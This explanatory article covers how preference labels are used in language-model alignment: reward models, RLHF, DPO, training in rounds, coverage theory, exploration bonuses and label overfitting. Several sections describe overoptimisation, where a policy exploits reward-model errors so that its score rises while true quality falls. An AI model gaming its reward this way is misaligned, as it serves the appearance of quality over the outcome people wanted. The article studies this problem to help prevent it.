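# Using preference data in stages or all at once in alignment training

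## What preference data is and how it can be divided

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns from example answers written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers next train it on preference data, records of which of two responses a judge preferred. This step is a large part of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want. It relies on the fact that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

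Preference data is expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a labelling company at about $500,000. A developer can collect all the data first and train on it at once, or divide it. Dividing it can mean training on one part at a time, or seeing what the partly trained model writes before paying for more labels. Many teams divide their data, and many of them report better models as a result, but it is harder to tell how much the division itself contributed.

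A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the judge preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. The user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record by how much or why. A preferred response can also be incorrect. As Lambert points out, a model can still learn from the better of two wrong responses.

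### From labels to a trained model

Learning from such labels takes an assumption about how a judge's choice relates to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the judge picks each response half the time. The judge picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 95% of the time if it leads by three. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

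Nobody observes $r$ directly. Developers estimate it with a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. They adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the dataset, $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") response, $y_l$ is the other ("losing") response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs. The loss falls as the reward model scores $y_w$ further above $y_l$.

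In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then guides the training of the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses, with parameters $\theta$. The goal is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

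The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, normally a copy of the fine-tuned model that training starts from. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy tends to drift towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. The score then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, a failure known as overoptimisation.

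Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the best policy for the goal above has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, scale it according to the response's score, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. What is left is a loss that the policy can minimise directly on preference pairs, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

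$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Training raises the winner's ratio relative to the loser's. Pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly have the most effect, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are one and every pair has equal weight. If a developer later replaces the reference model with the current policy, the ratios return to one and the weights become equal again.

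### Who wrote the responses

Preference data is on-policy if the policy being trained, or a very recent copy of it, generated the responses, and off-policy otherwise. The PRISM pair above is off-policy for training any third model, because Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4 generated its responses.

Preference data can be more or less on-policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this by the number of training steps, $s$, between updates to the model that writes the responses. At $s = 1$ the latest version of the policy writes every response, and at $s = \infty$ the starting model writes them all before training begins, which is offline training. The paper also tests $s = 5$, 10 and 100. "On-policy" is often used more loosely in discussions of preference data, and Lambert describes a usage that includes responses from the same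 family of models.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters which model wrote the responses. Lambert describes two views. One is that some responses should come from the model being trained. The newer view, called "delta learning", is that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than where they came from. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 teams applied the newer view to their open models in 2025, pairing preferred responses from a large Qwen model with rejected responses from a tiny one.

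"Offline" also means different things for RLHF and DPO. In offline DPO, the policy never trains on its own new responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an offline RLHF baseline in which all the human labels are for responses from the starting model. The policy then trains on new responses that it generates and the reward model scores, so only the human labels are collected in advance.

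### Six ways to use 60,000 labels

Suppose a developer has a fine-tuned model and can afford 60,000 labels.

The simplest plan is to collect all the data in one batch. The starting model writes two responses to each of 60,000 prompts, judges label every pair, and the developer trains on the whole set for one or more epochs (full passes over the data).

The developer could instead split the same 60,000 pairs into three chunks of 20,000 and train on them one after another, without adding any text or labels. In stepwise DPO, which Kim, Kim and colleagues proposed in *sDPO* (2024), the model trained on one chunk serves as both the starting point and the reference model for the next.

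A third plan uses all 60,000 labels to train a reward model and then keeps that model fixed. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new preference pair. After some training on these pairs, the improved policy generates new responses, and the process repeats for as many rounds as the developer likes. The number of pairs can grow far beyond 60,000, but they all depend on the same human judgements and inherit the reward model's errors.

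Alternatively, the developer can buy new labels for each round. They buy 20,000 on the starting model's responses, train, buy 20,000 on the new model's responses, train again, and spend the rest of the budget on a third round. Human labels tend to arrive in instalments anyway, since vendors deliver them in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks. The rounds can also be much shorter. Asghari and colleagues compare rounds of 25,600 labels with a version that updates both models after every 64, which for 60,000 labels would mean more than 900 updates. With long rounds, they retrain both models from scratch each time on all the data gathered so far, so shortening the rounds quickly increases the computation needed.

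New rounds do not guarantee new kinds of response. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), which lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems trained in rounds, notes that a policy may never write the best response if it gives that response a very small probability. Active selection, in which the developer chooses what to label by how informative the label is expected to be, partly addresses this. If the policy writes sixteen responses to each of 60,000 prompts, there are 120 possible pairs per prompt and 7.2 million in all, and the budget covers fewer than one in a hundred of them. Asghari and colleagues attach a hundred small networks to the reward model and send the judge the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, their method picked the pair "positive" and "Neutral." rather than "Positive."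 and "Positive sentiment."

The last plan divides the data by use instead of by time. In the standard pipeline, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, fine-tuning needs good answers, the reward model needs comparisons, and policy training needs only prompts. The developer might fine-tune on the winning responses from 10,000 pairs, fit the reward model to 40,000 pairs, and keep the last 10,000 prompts for the policy, ignoring their labels. The reward model then has to score responses to prompts it was not trained on. Some methods instead use the same label for two purposes. When the model that generated a public dataset's responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the winning responses and then run DPO on the same pairs.

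### What changes along with the schedule

Training on 60,000 preference pairs already happens in small batches. If the developer shuffles the pairs, splits them into three chunks, trains for one epoch on each, and doesn't change the reference model or the learning rate schedule, the result is the same as training for one epoch on all the pairs at once. Any benefit from staging must come from something else that changes with it, and there are four candidates.

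One choice in dividing preference data is the order of the chunks, which may run from easy to hard or from one source to another. The final chunk influences the model last.

The reference model is another. Updating it after each stage means that the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved since the last update, so the policy can move further in total. Suppose two stages use the same scores $r$ and each reaches its optimum, with the first stage's policy as the second stage's reference. In the exact solution above, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ then applies twice, which gives $e^{2r/\beta}$, the same result as a single stage with half the $\beta$. A single run with a weaker penalty may therefore produce the same gain as updating the reference model.

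The model that wrote the responses may also change. New rounds can improve coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses a good policy would give. Most people who recommend training in rounds have this change in mind, and splitting a fixed dataset into chunks does not produce it.

Finally, training methods differ in how many times they pass over the data. A developer who keeps training one model on a growing set of labels reuses the oldest labels in every round, whereas starting afresh each round avoids this. Prompts can repeat even when responses do not. In one set of experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, with 32 steps per epoch, so each prompt was used about 47 times.

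| Division | Order | Reference model | Writer of the responses | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of a fixed dataset | random, or easy to hard | often moves after each chunk | same as in one batch | may differ by chunk |
| Rounds, unchanged reward model | follows the rounds | fixed or moving | the updated policy | prompts often repeat |
| Rounds with new labels | follows the rounds | fixed or moving | the updated policy | older labels may get more |
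| Active selection | follows the model's uncertainty | fixed or moving | usually the current policy | as in the rounds it accompanies |
| Separate jobs | follows the pipeline | depends on the fine-tuning data | may differ by job | one job per label, or several |

A single method can combine several of these features. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists stepwise DPO both among methods that sort data by difficulty and among methods whose reference model changes during training. Both classifications are correct, so a comparison between stepwise and ordinary DPO cannot by itself show which feature caused a difference in results. Interpreting any experiment on staging requires knowing which of the four features it varied while holding the other three fixed.

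Experiments also differ in whether they measure quality per label, which is how good the model becomes with a given number of labels, or final quality, which is how good it is after training on all the data. Asghari and colleagues measure quality per label. They plot how often a larger reward model, standing in for human annotators, rates the trained model's responses above the starting model's, against the number of labels used. Their active selection method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. However, a method can need fewer labels and still end up no better than its rival once labels are plentiful. When the experiment divides a fixed dataset into chunks, only final quality can differ, because both sides of the comparison use the same labels.

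## Theory of collecting preferences in rounds

Preference labels can only cover responses that already exist. If the starting model rarely gives good answers, most pairs in a batch contain two mediocre answers, and the labels carry little information about the answers the developer wants.

Suppose the starting model writes the best response to a prompt with probability 1 in 1,000. A pair holds two responses, so about one pair in 500 contains the best one. If all 60,000 labels go to this prompt, to keep the arithmetic simple, a single batch contains about 120 such pairs. Suppose the developer instead labels 20,000 pairs first and trains on them, which raises the response's probability tenfold. About one pair in 50 then contains it. The first 20,000 pairs include it about 40 times, and the next 20,000 about 400 times.

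Rounds work only if the model sometimes produces the good response. If it initially does so with probability 1 in 1,000,000, there is an 89% chance that none of the 60,000 pairs contains that response, in which case no label shows that it is good.

### Coverage and the cost of a single batch

The usual measure of this problem is the coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

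Here $\mu$ is the distribution from which the responses in the data were sampled, and $\pi$ is the policy the developer wants to reach. In the example, suppose the good response scores one point higher than every other response and $\beta = 0.1$. The exact solution for the best policy multiplies the good response's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.1% to about 96%. The coefficient is therefore about 960. If a first round raises the response's probability to 1%, the coefficient for the second round's data falls to about 96.

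Coverage determines how many labels a single batch needs. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reviews the standard argument. A reward model fitted to $n$ labels has an average error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on responses like those in its data. The best policy may produce some responses $C$ times as often as they appear in the data, so the error on its responses can be $C$ times as large. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best policy then takes about $C^2/\epsilon^2$ labels. Ignoring constants, that is a million labels when $C = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

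This number of labels is enough, but the argument does not show that it is necessary. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from the starting model's responses needs at least on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ labels, where $\epsilon$ is now the distance between the learned and the best parameters. A large enough batch can still succeed whenever $C$ is finite, but with poor coverage each further gain in accuracy takes more labels.

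The training method also affects how much coverage is needed. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that offline DPO has no performance guarantee unless the starting model covers every possible policy. Some of those policies always give one fixed response, so $C$ must be at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. RLHF with a fixed reward model only needs coverage of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model, because it samples responses from the model during training and can use them to measure how far the model has drifted. DPO compares probabilities only on the responses in its dataset, so it can shift probability onto text that no judge has seen. The paper therefore proposes a hybrid, HyPO, which runs DPO on the labelled pairs and uses fresh, unlabelled responses to control the KL divergence.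 On a summarisation task, HyPO beat DPO and stayed closer to the reference model, so some of the benefit of fresh responses requires no new labels.

### How a second round reduces the cost

Kim and colleagues analyse the simplest way of buying labels in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes a new batch of pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO trains on that batch alone, always with the original model as reference. Let $r_k$ be the distance from the best parameters after round $k$, and $C(r_k)$ the worst coverage of any policy within that distance. Apart from constants and logarithms, the proof gives

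$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of labels in the round. A smaller error improves coverage, and better coverage makes the next error smaller still. The process starts only if the batch is large enough for the starting coverage. Below that threshold, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

With a starting coverage of $C = 1{,}000$, a target error of $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a bound of $R = 7$ on how far the best parameters can be from the starting ones, offline learning needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2 = 100{,}000$ labels. Learning in rounds needs batches as large as the greater of $C$ and $R^2/\epsilon^2$, here 4,900, and about $\ln(R/\epsilon) \approx 4$ rounds, for a total of roughly 20,000 labels. These figures omit constants, including one in the proof that is about 2,800 and multiplies a term that grows with the number of features, so the theorem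 describes how the number of labels scales but can't determine how many a project needs. It also suggests that, under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, the middle rounds can be small, with most labels going to the first round, when coverage is poor, and the last, when precision matters.

Kim and colleagues also tested the idea on summarisation, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model as the judge. The policy kept improving over five rounds of DPO, but when trained for five epochs on only the first round's pairs, it soon stopped improving and then got worse. The comparison favours rounds, although the version with rounds also received five times as many labels.

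The two-round method of Zhao and colleagues separates the cost of coverage from the cost of precision:

1. The starting model writes about $D^2/\beta^2$ pairs, where $D^2$ measures how far the scores on any response can be wrong when they are accurate on average for the starting model's responses.
2. A reward model fitted to these labels gives an intermediate policy.
3. The intermediate policy writes about $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ new pairs.
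4. A reward model fitted to both sets gives the final policy.

The first round only has to estimate every score to within about $\beta$. Because the best policy depends on scores divided by $\beta$, such errors change its probabilities by at most a constant factor, about 55 in the proof. The intermediate policy therefore covers the best policy well, however poor the starting coverage was. The KL penalty also makes the objective curved near its optimum, so small score errors lower it only in proportion to their square. This is why the second round needs $1/\epsilon$ labels instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

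With $D^2 = 100$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the method needs 10,000 labels in the first round and 1,000 in the second. Halving $\epsilon$ adds 1,000 labels, whereas under the older bound for a single batch it would quadruple the total. Both rounds' label counts are also multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores and is about 150 for a range of five points.

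Other methods combine an initial dataset with later rounds. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier hybrids need about as many online rounds as there are possible responses. Kim and colleagues reduce the number to two by choosing the initial data more carefully. In each round, half the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed mixture of prompts and responses chosen to be informative in every direction of the feature space. The number of labels then doesn't depend on the starting model's coverage. However, computing the mixture requires known features and a separate optimisation over the possible responses to every prompt.

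### Exploration bonuses

All these results leave open what to do when the starting model almost never writes the best response. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary rounds can then fail even with only two possible responses. The paper studies Online DPO, which adds one newly labelled pair per round and retrains on all the pairs so far. For small $\beta$, there is a starting model from which, with constant probability, every policy remains at least 1/8 short of the best for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This is about 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. Labelling large batches from each policy does not avoid the problem, because the policy still doesn't write the best response.

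Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other, $\tilde y$. A judge labels the pair, and the next policy is the one that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi; i)$$

The first sum is the exploration bonus, with weight $\alpha$, and the second is the DPO loss on all pairs so far. Minimising the first sum lowers the probability of responses that the reference model generated, which leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones.

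The bonus is a form of optimism, a standard reinforcement learning principle of acting as if uncertain options were as good as the data allow. In DPO, a response's score is the log-ratio term plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $\beta \log Z(x)$ represents the value the best policy can achieve on that prompt. If the labels fix a familiar response's score, lowering its probability implies a higher achievable value, and therefore better responses elsewhere. The policy then tries some of these responses, which either win their comparisons or produce labels that correct the estimate.

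Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after a number of rounds proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\epsilon^2$, where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the coverage of the best possible data distribution, regardless of how the starting model behaves. With two responses, an even mixture covers every policy to within a factor of 2, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 2 in the example where Online DPO failed. The guarantee assumes that the set of policies contains the best one, that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that training finds the exact minimum of a loss that may have local minima. The number of labels also includes a factor of $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 160,000 for a range of three points.

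In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after three rounds. The same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3%. This difference is smaller than the 3 to 4 points by which the XPO paper reports that results can vary between random seeds.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that optimism often leads to the wrong comparisons. They first examine VPO, a related method in which the current policy writes both responses. In their example, response A has a score of 1, and B and C have a score of 0. If the first pair leaves out A, the bonus can make B and C attractive because their scores relative to A are uncertain. The policy then keeps comparing B with C, which provides no information about A. It has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half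 a point short of the best policy for exponentially many rounds, about 11,000 if scores range over one point and $\beta = 0.1$.

XPO avoids this by taking one response from the reference model, but that causes another problem when the reference model is poor. Suppose that model almost always writes a response that scores 0, while two better responses score 10 and 8. Both better responses win more than 99.9% of their comparisons with the poor one, so the labels barely show which of the two is better. A direct comparison would favour the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that sampling of this kind can remain stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range. This is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which has an exponential factor in that range. The failure they prove is modest, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with probability of at least 1 in 64.

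Li and Yan fix this by comparing the current policy with the previous round's policy and by also measuring the bonus relative to the latest policy. Opponents improve along with the policy, so comparisons remain informative. Over $T$ rounds the total shortfall grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no exponential dependence on any other quantity. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 0.52, and halving the average shortfall takes about 4.3 times as many rounds. They prove this for a finite list of responses to one fixed question and report no experiments with language models.

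### How many rounds are enough

Results on duelling bandits give a more direct answer about the number of rounds. In this problem a learner has $K$ fixed options and makes $T$ noisy pairwise comparisons to find the best. Its regret is the total cost of having compared inferior options along the way. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that must fix its comparisons in advance for each of $B$ batches. Their basic algorithm compares every remaining pair of options, discards options that clearly lose, and makes many more comparisons per pair in the next batch. Its regret is at most

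$$\frac{3K^2\, T^{1/B} \log(6TK^2B)}{\epsilon_{\min}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest margin above 50% by which the best option beats an inferior one. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than a constant times $K T^{1/B}/(B^2\epsilon_{\min})$. For 60,000 comparisons, the factors that change most with the number of batches are:

| Batches $B$ | $T^{1/B}$, from the algorithm's bound | $T^{1/B}/B^2$, from the lower limit |
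|---|---|---|
| 2 | 245 | 61 |
| 3 | 39 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 2.7 | 0.02 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few batches. With $B = \ln T$ batches, here 11, the factor falls to 2.7, and even 60,000 batches of one comparison each could only reduce it to 1. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) strengthens this result by showing that a number of batches proportional to $\log T$ gives the best possible growth of regret with $T$, provided that one option beats each of the others more than half the time. For ordinary bandits, where each option returns a numerical reward, *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) reports that optimal regret requires at least about $\log T/\log\log T$ batches. For 60,000 trials that is 4.6, again up to a constant.

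The number of rounds is therefore small in each case: two in the analysis by Zhao and colleagues, about four in the example based on Kim and colleagues, and perhaps five to eleven for bandits. None of these results suggests that the 900 or more updates possible with 60,000 labels would change how the cost scales, although a constant factor of two or three in the number of labels would matter to anyone paying for them. Minimizing regret is also a different goal from a developer's, because regret counts every poor option the learner compares during training, while a developer mostly cares about the final model.

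### When repeated rounds become unstable

More rounds can also do harm. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when a policy trains on its own responses indefinitely. They assume that the true preference probabilities are known exactly, so none of the problems they find come from a shortage of labels. Their main analysis uses identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that works with win rates and does not assume a hidden score. Each round produces the policy

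$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)}(y)\, e^{w_t(y)/\beta}$$

where $w_t(y)$ is how often response $y$ beats the responses in that round's data. Two settings control the feedback. A share $\lambda$ of the data comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference model is a mixture of the original model and the current policy, with $\alpha = 0$ for the original alone and $\alpha = 1$ for the current policy alone.

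Suppose preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\frac{1}{2} + a$. Such cycles can arise when judges weigh different qualities in different comparisons. If the policy leans slightly towards A, then C wins more often, so the next policy leans towards C, and later towards B. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates and never settles if

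$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With 70% win rates, $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed reference model and all data from the current policy, the left side is 1.33, so the policy oscillates. Taking half the data from a fixed source reduces the left side to 0.33, and the policy converges. If the reference model also follows the current policy with $\alpha = 0.9$, the left side rises to 1.14 and the policy oscillates again.

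When judges rank the responses consistently, repeated rounds instead make the policy lose diversity and move far from the original model. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy's advantages accumulate until it always gives the top-ranked response. For smaller $\alpha$ it retains some variety, but less as $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ grows. As in two-stage training, updating the reference model weakens the penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, repeated rounds of exact DPO with a partly moving reference lead to the same policy as a single run with a penalty of $\beta(1-\alpha)$, which at $\alpha = 0.9$ is a tenth of the $\beta$ the developer chose. The average score can still rise, because the policy concentrates on the response judges like best.

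Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about REBEL, a method that trains a policy to match differences in reward and updates the reference model every round. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, REBEL's AlpacaEval 2 score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% in the fifth, while a version that corrected for the moving reference reached 44.1% in that round. The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are much smaller than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues describe for the same benchmark.

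The evidence for oscillation comes from simulations that did not involve training a language model. Chen and colleagues built tables of preferences among four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses on several qualities, and iterated their formula 3,000 times on each table. Stronger feedback produced larger oscillations on the cyclic tables and more concentrated policies on the consistent ones. However, they created the cycles by picking a quality at random for each comparison, and even then found only 118 cyclic tables, compared with 4,924 consistent ones.

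These results are compatible with the convergence theorem of Kim and colleagues because the theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a fixed reference model. Bradley-Terry preferences cannot form cycles, and a fixed reference model prevents the penalty from weakening round by round. Developers who train in rounds should treat collecting new responses and changing the reference model as separate choices, because the arguments for better coverage support only collecting new responses.

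### Assumptions that fail for language models

The most common assumption in these guarantees is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats all judges as following one hidden score. Real judges disagree, and the same judge may value brevity in one answer and detail in another. When a stronger language model supplies the labels, training in rounds moves the policy closer to that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

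For their main theorem, Kim and colleagues assume that a policy is a simple function of fixed, known features and that each round finds the exact optimum. But a language model's internal features change during training, which stops well before an exact optimum. The bandit results assume that the learner can repeatedly compare a short list of options, but a language model has more possible responses than anyone could list, and a developer usually labels one pair per prompt.

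This last difference can help a language model. The worst-case bounds treat a response as unknown until the data cover it, but a real model generalises. Labels that favour clear explanations on some prompts can make clear explanations more likely on others, including ones no judge has seen. Coverage measured response by response may therefore greatly overstate how many labels are needed. This coverage also can't be checked directly, because the coefficient is a maximum over all possible responses.

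Finally, the theorem of Kim and colleagues assumes that each round uses a fresh batch of labels and none from earlier rounds, so no label directly influences two rounds. Developers who have paid for human labels rarely discard them after one round, and training on them again introduces a risk of overfitting that the theorem does not cover.

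## Reusing the same preference labels

A second pass over the same labels adds no new information about what judges prefer. It can still help if the model didn't learn all it could from the first pass, but it also gives the model another chance to fit noise in individual judgements. Developers also reuse labels for different purposes when they use the same judgements to train the reward model, train the policy and choose the best version of the policy.

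### How one label can mislead a reward model

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem of repeated passes with three responses to a single prompt. Response A has a true score of 1, and B and C have a true score of 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model A beats either of them 73% of the time. Judges compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once.

A wins about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons, which implies a score gap of $\ln(731/269) \approx 1.0$, with a standard error of only about 0.07. C has a 27% chance of winning the single comparison. If it wins, that comparison's term in the loss is $-\log\sigma(r_C - r_A)$, which keeps falling as C's score rises further above A's, so no finite gap minimises it. A reward model that fits the data fully therefore ranks C first by an unbounded margin, and a policy that maximises this model's score gives a response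 worth 0 instead of 1.

The gap grows with repeated passes, so stopping early keeps the error small. As the model ranks C above A more confidently, that one label has less effect on it, so the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of passes. Each extra point takes about 2.7 times as many passes as the one before.

Collecting more data solves the problem only if the rare comparison also appears more times. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example in which each of $n$ comparisons involves C with probability $1/n$. For any $n$ above 500, C has at least a 36% chance of appearing exactly once, and when it does, it wins with probability above 26%. The fitted model therefore fails at least 9% of the time, however large the dataset.

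Most preference datasets for language models are more extreme than this example, because judges label nearly every pair only once. A real reward model uses one network to score all the responses, so labels on similar prompts can counteract a misleading label. This protection weakens once the network is large enough, or has trained on a pair often enough, to memorise that pair's label.

### Why a single step is safer

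Suppose all three scores start out equal. The model then predicts 50% for every comparison, and each label pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step on the whole dataset

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') = \alpha\,\big[(n_+(a) - n_-(a)) - (n_+(a') - n_-(a'))\big]$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count a response's wins and losses, and $\alpha$ is the step size with constants absorbed. The score depends only on net wins. In the unlucky case above, A has 731 wins and 270 losses, for a net of 461. B has a net of −462, and C has a net of 1. A still ranks first by a wide margin, because a response that appears once cannot gain more than one net win.

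Training in one step protects the model from a poor response that won a few comparisons by luck, but it also undervalues an excellent response that few judges have seen. For example, a response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins, so it outranks one that wins all 50 of its comparisons and has 50 net wins.

The theorem also doesn't show that training should stop after one epoch. An epoch over 60,000 pairs in batches of 64 contains about 940 steps, and how far the scores move over those steps depends on the learning rate.

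### Replacing labels with the model's predictions

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to train for more passes but soften the labels along the way. Each label $y$ starts at 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each pass, the method moves it towards the model's own prediction:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,y_t + \eta\,\sigma\big(r_{t+1}(a) - r_{t+1}(a')\big)$$

The setting $\eta$ controls how fast labels change. In the language model experiments it was 0.7.

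C's lucky win is one comparison in 1,001, so it barely moves the scores, and the model still predicts about 50% for that pair. The label falls from 1 to 0.65 after the first pass, then to 0.55 and 0.51, by which time it hardly pushes the scores apart. If the model has already learned that A beats B 73% of the time, the labels on the comparisons A won fall to 0.81, and those on the comparisons it lost rise to 0.51. Their average is still 0.73, so the one-point gap between A's and B's scores remains.

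The method works only if labels change faster than the scores of rarely compared responses and more slowly than the scores of frequently compared ones. Zhu and colleagues also analyse a simplified version with one label per pair of responses instead of one per comparison. If that version runs until nothing changes, every response ends up with the same score, so it also has to stop before then. They also tried weighting each comparison by the model's confidence, which has a better theoretical end point but performed worse and still overfitted.

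Their main experiment used human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, which a 6-billion-parameter reward model relabelled so that the true scores were known. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With ordinary labels, the loss on unseen pairs began to rise after one or two epochs, whereas with softened labels it kept falling. When they trained policies with the ordinary reward model, the true score began to fall after a few thousand steps, even though they had picked that reward model's best checkpoint. The true score kept rising when they used the reward model trained on softened labels.

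On a summarisation dataset, extra epochs hardly reduced the ordinary reward model's accuracy, yet the policies still differed substantially. A reward model can therefore be accurate on unseen pairs and still make errors that matter once a policy exploits them. The policies in these experiments had only 125 million parameters and were trained with a very weak KL penalty of 0.001, which makes exploitation easy. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the difference.

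### Overfitting in developers' reward models

Developers have had the same problem with human labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. It trained on each pair only once, but was updated on the same response up to eight times.

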